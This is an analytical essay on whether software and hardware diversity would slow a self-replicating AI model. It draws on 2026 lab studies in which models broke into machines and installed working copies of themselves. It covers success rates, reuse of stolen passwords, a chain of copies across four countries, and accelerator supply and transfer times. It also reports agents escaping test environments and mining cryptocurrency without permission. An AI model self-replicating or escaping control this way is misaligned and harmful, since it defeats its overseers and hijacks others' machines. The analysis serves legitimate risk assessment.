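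The most recent case is PHP, a programming language that underpins 70% of websites, according to an article quoted in Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. News of the flaws had leaked, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to use them to 17 October. Organisations around the world scrambled to respond, according to Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Some websites went into maintenance mode, apparently as a precaution, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that Japanese banks had gone offline.

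The mass break-in many people feared had not happened by late October. On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack, despite millions of attempts. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread exploitation as of 26 October, although one researcher had recorded 35 successes against decoy servers he had made easy to attack. For 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a running tally by a company that monitors internet attacks, lists 209,276 attempts and two successes, both against the company's own vulnerable decoys.

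Smaller attacks on real targets did succeed. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an intruder, possibly linked to China, who took over 25 servers with an attack developed partly by AI. By 4 November, the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described servers as being ravaged, so the late-October counts may be out of date.

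Differences in configuration are one plausible reason for the low success rate. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media UK that an attack that works on one server is different from one that "succeeds across many configurations". But Calderone also said that another company, Trail of Bits, had an unreleased attack that, according to its chief executive, worked on standard settings with two common kinds of web server and two families of processor. If so, the variety among PHP servers raised the skill needed to attack them but did not make them immune. Emergency patches and closed websites also protected many servers in those first days, and nobody has separated their effect from that of configuration.

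### The AI computing stack

The computers that run large AI models are more alike than computers in general. Most use Nvidia chips and the Nvidia software that controls them, the Linux operating system, and one of a few inference programs. A few companies own a large share of these computers.

The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Nvidia chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon provided much of the rest. Nvidia also had 94% of shipments of graphics cards sold separately for desktop computers in the second quarter of 2025, according to the market analysts Jon Peddie Research. These cards can run small and medium-sized models.

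Linux has run all 500 of the world's fastest listed supercomputers since November 2017, though these are only a rough guide to commercial AI data centres. The market for cloud computing, in which customers rent machines over the internet, is also concentrated in a few companies. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share at about 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. The shares for AI work alone may differ.

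Popular inference programs such as vLLM and SGLang are free, so their market shares can't be calculated from sales. They are also not fully independent of one another. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that inference software from Meta and Nvidia, as well as vLLM and SGLang, had contained the same unsafe piece of code because programmers had copied it from one project to another. Garcia and colleagues found similar overlap within families of operating systems, but this code had spread between rival companies.

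Nvidia's supporting software can also be a shared weak point. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in the Nvidia software that gives containers access to the chips. Cloud machines use containers to keep different customers' programs separate, and the flaw could let a program escape from its container. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. Nvidia had fixed the flaw before Wiz published the details.

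Differences in software and hardware would probably hinder a large model copying itself less than they would hinder a program spreading among ordinary computers. The machines best able to run such a model may be among the most alike, so a copy that works on one of them should need little change to work on many others. Some differences remain, since data centres have several generations of chips with different amounts of memory. But the machines' small number, their locations and who runs them protect them more than these differences do.

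### Uniform fleets are easier to manage

Similar machines are also easier to defend. An operator with 10,000 identical servers can test a patch once and install it everywhere, and a server that behaves differently stands out. Birman and Schneider made a similar argument for uniform configurations in the monoculture debate. Varied software can take more work to patch. In the Log4j clean-up, each organisation first had to find out which of its many products contained the flaw.

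In the growth model, the defenders of a uniform fleet can offset its greater vulnerability by cleaning infected machines faster. Suppose that a program can infect 18% of the machines in a mixed fleet and 90% of those in a uniform fleet. If staff take 20 hours to clean each machine in the mixed fleet, the staff of the uniform fleet would have to do it in four hours to keep the reproduction number the same. That seems achievable for a well-run data centre with automatic monitoring and a standard system image to reinstall, but it would be unrealistic for home computers, however similar they are.

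Cloud companies can also switch machines off without the customer's cooperation, because they control the hardware and the power supply. The internet providers that warned Conficker's victims, by contrast, could only hope that people would act. Cloud companies have less control over software. They usually patch the layer beneath their customers' rented machines, while the customers maintain their own operating systems and programs, and some do it badly.

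Central management creates a new weakness because all the machines then share the management system. CrowdStrike's security product crashed its customers' machines. An intruder who took over such a system could reach every machine it manages without needing a flaw in any of them, much as NotPetya entered companies through an update to accounting software. Sending updates to a few machines first reduces the danger, and CrowdStrike promised to do this after the failure, but it also delays urgent patches. That delay matters more when attempts to exploit a flaw begin four days before the patch, as they did with PHP.

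## Laboratory tests of AI-driven spread across mixed networks

Two operating systems that share few flaws are still vulnerable to an intruder who can find a separate flaw in each. The history of worms and botnets can't show how well an AI program would do this. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested this by having AI programs break into purpose-built targets and install copies there.

### Tests that granted access in advance

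Earlier tests did not require models to break into a machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a machine and checked whether they could set up working copies of themselves. Eleven of 32 models succeeded, including some with as few as 14 billion parameters. Air and colleagues report that one 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 70% of its attempts.

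AISI's *RepliBench*, also from 2025, divided replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups and scored five leading models. It concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the tasks. In 15 of the 20 groups, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it completes each of ten steps 90% of the time, it will finish the whole sequence only 35% of the time.

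*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates the study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that models can replicate on their own and *RepliBench* as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study tested whether a model could spread through a network of different kinds of machines that it had to break into, so they provide little evidence on whether those differences would limit its spread.

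### A mixed network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues tested AI-driven spread across a mixed network in June 2026. The network imitated a company's and had 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a physical server. There were 25 Linux servers and workstations, four Windows servers, and four connected devices such as a printer and a camera. The Linux machines ran several distributions (versions of Linux from different publishers). Five of the Linux machines stood in for machines with accelerators.

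The researchers planted at least one flaw in every machine. Some were publicly known software bugs, and others were setup mistakes such as default passwords. Most flaws appeared on only one or two machines, so a conventional worm that exploits a single flaw would usually have stopped spreading almost immediately.

The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator. Software around the model supplied technical information and handled the routine parts of installing a copy. The researchers started one copy on one machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times. Copies sometimes rewrote their own code, which made the worm's logs unreliable, so the researchers also inspected the machines directly.

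On average, the worm found the planted flaw in 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a working copy on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues also write that it took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches takeovers as a share of the 31.3 machines where the worm found the flaw. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs.

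The worm kept spreading from one platform to another, well beyond the few machines that shared its first victim's flaw, so differences in software did not stop this adaptive program. The experiment doesn't show how much those differences slowed the worm, because Guan and colleagues did not run it on a network of identical machines for comparison.

### Where the attempts failed

The worm identified the planted flaw in 82% of its attempts. The paper also reports a 44% takeover rate, which seems to cover only attempts that had already found the flaw. Its counts for individual machines add up to 337 takeovers in 996 attempts, or 34%, which is close to 44% of 82% (36%). Of the takeovers, 88% led to a working copy, so about three in ten of all attempts produced one.

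In two-thirds of the failed takeovers, the worm found the flaw and chose a suitable method, but its code for carrying out the attack was faulty. In another quarter, it searched for the right type of flaw but did not identify which part of the machine contained it.

Human programmers contributed a lot to the high success rate for installation. When the model had to write every installation step itself, it kept making errors on machines with little software. The researchers therefore wrote tools for the usual steps and left the model to solve any remaining problems. Mirai's operators had dealt with differences between processors in a similar way.

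The worm did worse against Windows machines and web applications. The table adds up the published counts for each kind of machine.

| Kind of machine | Number | Takeovers, all runs | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | 4 | 50 of 60 (83%) | 64% |
| Linux, standing in for machines with accelerators | 5 | 56 of 65 (86%) | 58% |
| Other Linux | 20 | 200 of 300 (67%) | 46% |
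| Windows | 4 | 31 of 60 (52%) | 27% |

The third column counts each machine once per run but omits ten runs in which a setup error made one Linux machine invulnerable. The last column averages the individual machines' success rates. These counts come to 22.5 takeovers per run, slightly fewer than the published 23.1, so small differences between rows mean little.

Guan and colleagues attribute the weak results on Windows to the model's training. Security exercises mostly use Linux, and most written advice on managing Windows is written for people who click through menus. The model struggled with web applications because it had to work out the structure of an unfamiliar site and often invented pages that did not exist. Both weaknesses are specific to this model, and a better one might not have them.

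In the model, the worm's growth depends on the chance that an attempt to take over a randomly chosen machine succeeds. On this network, that chance was about 48% at the start. If every machine had been as easy to take over as the average connected device, it would have been 64%, and infections would have doubled in three-quarters of the time. If every machine had been as hard to take over as the average Windows server, doubling would have taken about 1.8 times as long. By this measure, the mixture slowed the worm a little compared with a network of only the easiest machines, but less than a network of only Windows servers would have.

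Even these modest differences may come from the flaws the researchers planted rather than from the platforms. Two of the machines ran the same version of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution. The worm took over one of them in all 15 runs, always on the first attempt. It took over the other in only one run, despite 54 attempts in total. The worm took over six machines in a third of the runs or fewer, and five of those ran Linux. Machines with the same operating system differed greatly in how easy they were to infect, as did the Windows computers that Muchnik and colleagues studied.

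The success rate was about 48% when averaged over machines but only 34% when averaged over attempts, because the worm took over the easy machines early and made most of its later attempts on the hard ones.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining machines were immune or would eventually have been compromised. The worm averaged only two attempts per machine per run. It tried the hardest one, an Ubuntu machine it compromised once, between three and four times a week. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, one in 54, the worm would have needed about ten weeks for a 50% chance of getting in. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single success, but it suggests that a seven-day test can make a delay in the worm's spread look like a permanent limit. Most failures came from the worm's own coding errors, so many of the remaining machines were probably not immune.

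Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read the published advisories and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). One of these flaws affected almost every major Linux distribution since 2017, so running several distributions would not have protected a company from it. Attackers outside the laboratory began exploiting another of the three within ten hours of its publication.

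### Speed, passwords and computing power

The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. If the number of copies rose steadily to half the network on day five and to 20.4 on day seven, each copy made a little under one attempt a day and produced a new copy about every four days. Slammer, by comparison, averaged 4,000 attempts per second on each infected machine. In the formula K = c·s, this worm had a high chance of success per attempt (s) but an extremely low rate of attempts (c).

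In one run, the worm spread much faster because the researchers had accidentally left a file with the administrator passwords for the whole network among the worm's files. The copies found the passwords and shared them. After 80 hours, the researchers shut down every copy except one that they overlooked, and it spread through the network again with the same passwords. Guan and colleagues excluded this run from their averages. It was a clear case of what Birman and Schneider called a trust attack, in which variety among the machines doesn't protect them because the same credentials open all of them.

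In the normal runs, the number of copies at first grew roughly linearly, although the growth model predicts exponential growth at that stage. This may be because the worm gained no computing power as it spread. The researchers had 30 accelerators for 15 networks, so they ran the worm's AI model on a shared pool that could handle about ten queries at a time for each network. When the worm took over a machine that stood in for one with an accelerator, it gained only a copy. A worm that also gained computing power might have sped up. However, Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with only one accelerator might have been slower than theirs.

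These runs also did not test the claim that such a worm has no central point to shut down. Every copy passed its queries back through the chain of earlier copies to the first machine, which sent them to the pool, so switching off the pool would have stopped every copy.

Guan and colleagues therefore tested whether the worm could set up the model on a physical accelerator. They gave it administrator access to the five Linux machines, with real accelerators attached. It installed the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). When it only had to install a copy that used a model running elsewhere, it succeeded in 30 of 32. This gap came mostly from the extra software that a model needs, and Guan and colleagues expect that better preparation would remove much of the difference. In the main runs, about half of the attempts on these five machines had ended in a takeover. If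 the two rates can be combined, slightly more than a third of attempts would have produced a copy with its own model.

Hardware varied very little in either test. The connected devices were virtual machines too, of a type that uses the host server's processor, so the worm had to handle the software of a printer or camera but not its processor. The network also contained no phones, Apple computers or Android devices. The experiment is good evidence about differences in server software and configuration, but almost none about differences in hardware.

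### A chain of copies across four countries

Air and colleagues, at the security lab Palisade Research, had tested the whole sequence a month earlier. In each of more than 1,000 runs, a model had to break into a machine, transfer a model's weights to it, and get that model running on the machine's own accelerators. The targets were simple web applications, each with one flaw and no defences. Breaking into one revealed login details for the machine hosting it, which seldom happens with real web applications.

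The table gives results for the first target and excludes runs in which the model refused the task. The Claude models installed a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters instead of copying themselves. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, develops the Qwen models and publishes their weights.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took over the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
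| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, produced one in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. Some models refused often, including GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs and so succeeded in 15% of all runs.

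In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 could already break into the first target every time. The rise from 6% to 81% over the next nine months came entirely from models getting much better at running another model after the break-in. Of the four conditions for spread, entry was easy on these targets and running the model was hard, even though the researchers had supplied suitable accelerators. Developers have since released stronger models than any in the table, so the rates are probably out of date.

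The comparison between Claude and Qwen is less reliable than the comparison between Claude versions. Each Claude model did the whole task in one session, whereas a Qwen model broke in and then handed the copying to a second Qwen session. Many of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model's runs failed at that handover. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 47% for its success rate.

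Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Using the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, they had copies from earlier runs attack a new target with a different flaw. These second-generation attempts succeeded 9% of the time, and third-generation attempts succeeded in 6% of the runs without a refusal. The copies broke in at high rates, so most failures again came from transferring and starting the model.

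In the best-known demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and from there to India. Each target had a different flaw. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The machines in this chain were far apart but differed little in technology. All four ran Ubuntu, had a single Nvidia data-centre accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, and were open to the internet in the same way. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the next target appeared under the same name, and the model never had to search for one. The chain shows that national borders and different hosting companies are no technical barrier to replication, though they could still be a legal barrier for whoever has to shut the copies down.

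Each copy in the chain took about 54 minutes, roughly a hundred times faster than the four days per copy in the experiment by Guan and colleagues. The tasks differed too much for a fair comparison, since the faster model had a single easy target with a known address and the slower one had to explore 33 machines while sharing limited computing power. But the gap gives some idea of how uncertain the rate of attempts is, and that rate matters as much as the number of susceptible machines in the growth model.

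### The simulated 13,000 copies

Palisade also published a simulator that projects spread from the success rates and times measured in its laboratory tests, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. In one scenario, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

We can reproduce the figure by assuming that every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and that 81% of attempts succeed. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1.81 in each round, or about 13,300 (1.81¹⁶) over the 16 rounds in 12 hours. These assumptions are therefore probably close to the simulator's own. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

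| Assumption | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 81% success, 45 minutes per attempt, unlimited targets | About 13,000 |
| 60 minutes per attempt | About 1,200 |
| 33% success, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B | About 100 |
| The original succeeds 81% of the time, its copies 19% | About 65 |
| One target in 20 is suitable | About 2 |

The fourth row corrects a mismatch between the simulation and the experiment. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model, not a copy of itself, and that Qwen model succeeded in only 19% of its own runs against the first target. Reaching 13,000 copies would require every new copy to be as capable as Claude. That is possible only if each one keeps sending requests to Claude over the internet, and Anthropic could block those requests.

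The other large assumption is about the supply of targets. The Qwen model needs two data-centre accelerators, so 13,000 copies would occupy 26,000 of them. If only one in 20 attempted targets were suitable, the number of copies would still grow exponentially, but it would barely double in 12 hours, and reaching 13,000 copies would take about a week. In this calculation, a shortage of suitable machines greatly delays the outbreak but can't cap it as long as the supply of targets is unlimited.

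### Would it work on a real network?

Outside experts objected that the targets in both studies were too easy. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. He doubted that it would work reliably even on a minimally defended company network. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University told Live Science that anything running vulnerable software has always been open to attack, and that prompt patching and strong passwords still help.

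Guan and colleagues chose flaws from lists of those that attackers really use, and they point out that most real attacks exploit known flaws and careless setup. This is a good answer to the criticism that the flaws were artificial, but not to the criticism that there were too many of them. They concede that their results do not show whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a mostly well-protected network.

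The share of machines with a usable flaw could greatly affect how fast a worm spreads. In the experiment, where every machine had a flaw, each copy produced another about every four days. If only one machine in 20 had a usable flaw, and the worm spent as long on each of the others before giving up, each copy would need about 80 days to produce another. Owners could then stop the outbreak by cleaning infected machines within 80 days on average. A worm that quickly recognised which machines it couldn't infect would lose less time, but neither study measured how quickly a model gives up.

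The experiments tested network layout less than any other difference between machines. Every machine on the test network could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Many companies divide their networks into segments so that, for example, a hijacked printer can't connect to the payroll server. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which discusses the experiment, notes that segmentation, patching, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords would all still break the worm's paths.

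The critics also expect defenders to notice such a program. Agee said basic monitoring could flag some of its scanning and repeated attempts. Guan and colleagues agree that their worm left obvious traces, but they had deliberately given it no means of hiding. They warn that a future version could use the same reasoning to avoid detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate unseen.

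Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence commented on the Palisade study in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. He said a full language model is far larger than a conventional worm, so copying one produces traffic that defenders might notice. He thought criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic concern than a frontier model roaming the internet.

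Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine in places that work with AI, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The ten-day figure may not apply here, because it describes intrusions in general, and somebody is likely to notice sooner when an expensive accelerator is suddenly busy with another task. Air and colleagues accept the objection about targets. They think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable accelerators is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, though they expect it to ease as capable models shrink and more organisations buy accelerators.

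Two other studies from 2026 included defences, although they tested attacks and not replication. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on simulated networks of up to 30 machines. Without defenders, the attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time. The researchers then added AI defenders, some of which defended competently while running on an organisation's own hardware. Monitoring made the most difference. Every successful move from one machine to another relied on login credentials. This is further evidence that attackers often get past differences between machines by using passwords, without needing a new flaw each time.

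*AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading AI systems could exploit real web flaws, advance through company-like networks and alter their attacks to get past some defences. But results varied widely from run to run, the systems often failed at long sequences of steps after the first break-in, and they set off warnings when defences were active. Replication requires such long sequences, so a defended network would probably have substantially reduced the success rates of both the worm and the Palisade models.

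However, real systems are not always well defended. In July 2026, models under evaluation reached systems outside their test environments, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) discusses the incident.

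## How many machines can run a capable model

Outside the laboratory, a self-copying model would have to find its own accelerators. Air and colleagues thought this would probably be the main bottleneck. How severe it would be depends heavily on the model's size.

### How much memory a model takes up

Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four countries, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, so the model fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator with room to spare. Storing each parameter in half a byte loses some accuracy but shrinks the weights to 13.5 gigabytes, which a good gaming card can hold.

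A running model also needs working memory, mostly for a record of the text it has read and written so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A session with 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) adds only about 0.28 gigabytes. A session with 128,000 tokens, which is more typical of an AI agent on a long task, would add sixteen times as much, or about 4.5 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6 compresses this record, and models that don't compress it need considerably more memory.

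Kimi K2.6 therefore needs at least seven 80-gigabyte accelerators, or three of the chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, which have about 186 gigabytes each. Some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. A model with 5 trillion would need 32 of the 80-gigabyte accelerators at half a byte per parameter, or 63 at one byte, not counting working memory. These figures are rough because the developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose the models' sizes.

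Several machines can share one model, but they need fast connections, because each new token has to pass through every part of the model in turn. If twenty home computers each hold a twentieth of a model and handing the work to the next computer takes 50 milliseconds, the model produces at most one token a second. Inside a data centre, each handover takes a small fraction of 50 milliseconds. Adding up the memory of scattered machines therefore overstates what they can run at a useful speed.

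### How many accelerators exist

Epoch AI has the most detailed public counts, which it estimates from chip companies' revenue and chip prices. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of them. Google shipped the second-largest number, mainly its own TPU chips for its own data centres. A copy set up for Nvidia chips would need a different runtime environment to use TPUs, so hardware differences matter here even among accelerators.

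Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data puts Nvidia's shipments up to October 2025 at 4.3 million H100 and H200 chips and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave similar totals of 4 million and 3 million, excluding China. All of these chips have at least 80 gigabytes of memory, so about seven million chips could each run Qwen3.6-27B alone.

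The figures for other companies' chips are less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of them a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two. The figures also include chips that buyers have received but not yet installed and chips that owners have retired.

In an appendix to their study of the AI worm, Guan and colleagues separately estimated that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in the four financial years ending in January 2026, and that most of these chips could each run the worm's model alone. They calculated the number shipped by dividing Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which they put at about $472 billion, by reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip.

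That estimate is probably too high, partly because of an error in addition. Guan and colleagues give Nvidia's data-centre revenue as $15.0 billion in the first year and $193.7 billion in the last. Epoch AI lists $47.5 billion and $115.3 billion for the two years between. The four years total about $372 billion, enough to buy 9 to 15 million chips at those prices. Data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment. Excluding it leaves roughly $315 billion, or 8 to 13 million chips, assuming that networking kept its usual share in the final quarter. This agrees with Epoch's estimate that Nvidia shipped about half of 20 million chips.

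Guan and colleagues also cite an analyst's figure of 3.76 million data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for roughly that year was under $13,000 per GPU, so many must have been cheaper chips, and some of those probably had too little memory for the worm's model. The appendix counts chips that Nvidia has sold but doesn't show how many are in machines that an intruder could reach.

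The stock has grown since these counts were made. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the one-year rise in the world's AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold, while Epoch's article on the compute crunch puts the growth rate at 3.4-fold. The number of chips grows more slowly than computing capacity because each generation is more powerful than the last.

### Who owns them

Epoch AI converts each chip's computing power into a number of Nvidia H100s so that it can compare owners with different chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. That was roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI also found that five American companies together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. The table combines these figures with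 others from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data. The figures in the second and last rows were calculated by subtraction.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | About 9 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | About 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI | About 850,000 | 4% |
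| xAI, an AI developer | About 550,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | About 3 million | 17% |

"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, firms that run their own AI, and research organisations such as the American national laboratories. Epoch AI's *FAQ* names these groups but has no full breakdown, so it doesn't show how many accelerators universities or ordinary companies own. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

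The large companies administer less of the hardware than their share suggests, because Epoch counts rented chips toward the cloud company that owns them, even when a customer chooses and maintains the software.

The stock also includes smuggled chips, which are harder to count. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The range is wide because outsiders struggle to track chips once they leave the main sales channels. Owners of smuggled chips may also be slow to report a hijacking, since they should not have them.

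Epoch's count leaves out gaming cards, so it covers almost no home computers. There are probably far more gaming cards than data-centre accelerators, but most have too little memory for a 54-gigabyte model, and many can't hold even the 13.5-gigabyte version.

Three million accelerators would outnumber the devices in Kimwolf, the botnet of television boxes, but they would occupy fewer than 400,000 servers, because data centres commonly put eight in each. A program that chose among a billion computers at random would try about 2,500 before finding one of these servers. The worm built by Guan and colleagues made a little under one attempt per copy per day, and at that rate one copy would need about seven years. Random search is a pessimistic assumption for the program, which would need less time if it quickly recognised unsuitable machines or started in a network with many accelerators. Still,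 the calculation shows that a suitable machine can be hard to find even when millions of accelerators exist.

### Moving the weights

The weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up 54 gigabytes, more than 100 million times the 404 bytes of the Slammer worm. A connection of 100 megabits per second carries 12.5 million bytes each second, so it would take 72 minutes to transfer the weights and about 32 millionths of a second to transfer Slammer. The table shows the time for other sizes, assuming that nothing else uses the connection.

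| What is copied | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, half a byte each | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 43 seconds |
| A larger model in the Palisade study | 119 GB | 2 hours 39 minutes | 95 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
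| 5 trillion parameters, one byte each | 5,000 GB | 4.6 days | 67 minutes |

The middle column is realistic for a good home or small-office connection, although many homes upload much more slowly than they download. The last column is closer to the speeds between servers in a data centre, where the machines that can run the larger models usually are.

These transfer times rule out an outbreak as fast as Slammer's, but they would hardly have delayed the AI worm in the laboratory. Each of its copies took about four days to produce another, so a 72-minute transfer would have added little more than 1% to that time. If a program spent time only on transfers, and each copy sent the weights to one new machine at a time, the number of copies could double every 72 minutes, which is faster than Mirai grew after its first few minutes. File size would be the main limit on speed only if AI programs became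 very quick at breaking into machines, or if the model were very large and the connection slow.

Jeff Watkins and other specialists told Live Science that large transfers might still expose the program, though they didn't provide data on how often defenders detect such transfers. Watkins also argued that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable, could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs so many resources.

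Such transfers are routine where people work with AI, as Air and colleagues replied. A new copy of an open-weight model can also download its weights from a public site instead of receiving them from the previous victim. To the network's owner, this looks like an employee trying out a new model, and on a home connection a 54-gigabyte download is no bigger than that of a large video game. The download would look more unusual in a dentist's office or on a server that has never run AI.

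Such downloads work only for models that are already public. A closed model's weights would have to leave its developer's systems at least once, and the developer has strong reason to watch for that. A program that downloads from a public site also depends on the site's operators, who could withdraw the file or look for unusual download patterns. Withdrawing a popular model would probably be much less effective than removing an infected package from npm, because other people may have copies elsewhere.

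### Whether owners would notice the missing computing time

A copied model has to keep running after the transfer, and time on an accelerator is valuable. Epoch AI assumed in its estimates for CoreWeave that an H100 rents for about $2 an hour. At that rate, a server with eight of them earns $384 a day, and a hijacked one either displaces paying work or uses hours that the owner hoped to sell. An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI, as much as a running microwave oven. Data-centre operators bill for computing time and monitor power and heat, so an idle server that suddenly becomes busy leaves several traces.

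The owner of a television box has none of these reasons to look. The box was cheap, sits idle for most of the day, and still plays films while someone else is using it. Nearly a million computers were still infected with Conficker after six years, partly because the infection caused their owners so little trouble.

Even a busy data centre has some idle chips. Epoch estimated CoreWeave's 2025 revenue by assuming a set of prices and that customers use its chips 80% of the time. The result was $4.93 billion, close to the actual $5.1 billion. This match supports the two assumptions only in combination, but if 80% is about right, roughly 100,000 of the company's 500,000 installed chips were idle at any moment. A program that ran only on idle chips would displace no paying work, but it would have to stop whenever a customer needed them, and its power use would still be visible.

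Spare computing capacity may be shrinking. Epoch AI found signs that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than the capacity to supply it, though it called these estimates highly uncertain. Owners who are turning customers away have a strong incentive to find out why a server is busy.

Owners therefore probably notice stolen accelerator time sooner than they notice a hijacked home device, but nobody seems to have published measurements of how much sooner. The ten-day median that Air and colleagues cited is for intrusions in general. According to Live Science, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described in December 2025 how an experimental AI agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The researchers found out, but one discovered case isn't enough to estimate how many go undiscovered or for how long.

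If each copy takes four days to produce another, as in the laboratory, the outbreak dies out when owners shut copies down within four days on average, no matter how many accelerators exist. Plausible detection times range from less than four days to more.

### How quickly small models catch up

A shortage of accelerators protects best against large models, but the model size needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched, on standard tests, the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for such tests.

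More recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its combined index of ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The larger gap probably better reflects how the models would compare on an unfamiliar task, such as working out how to get into a machine the model hasn't seen before.

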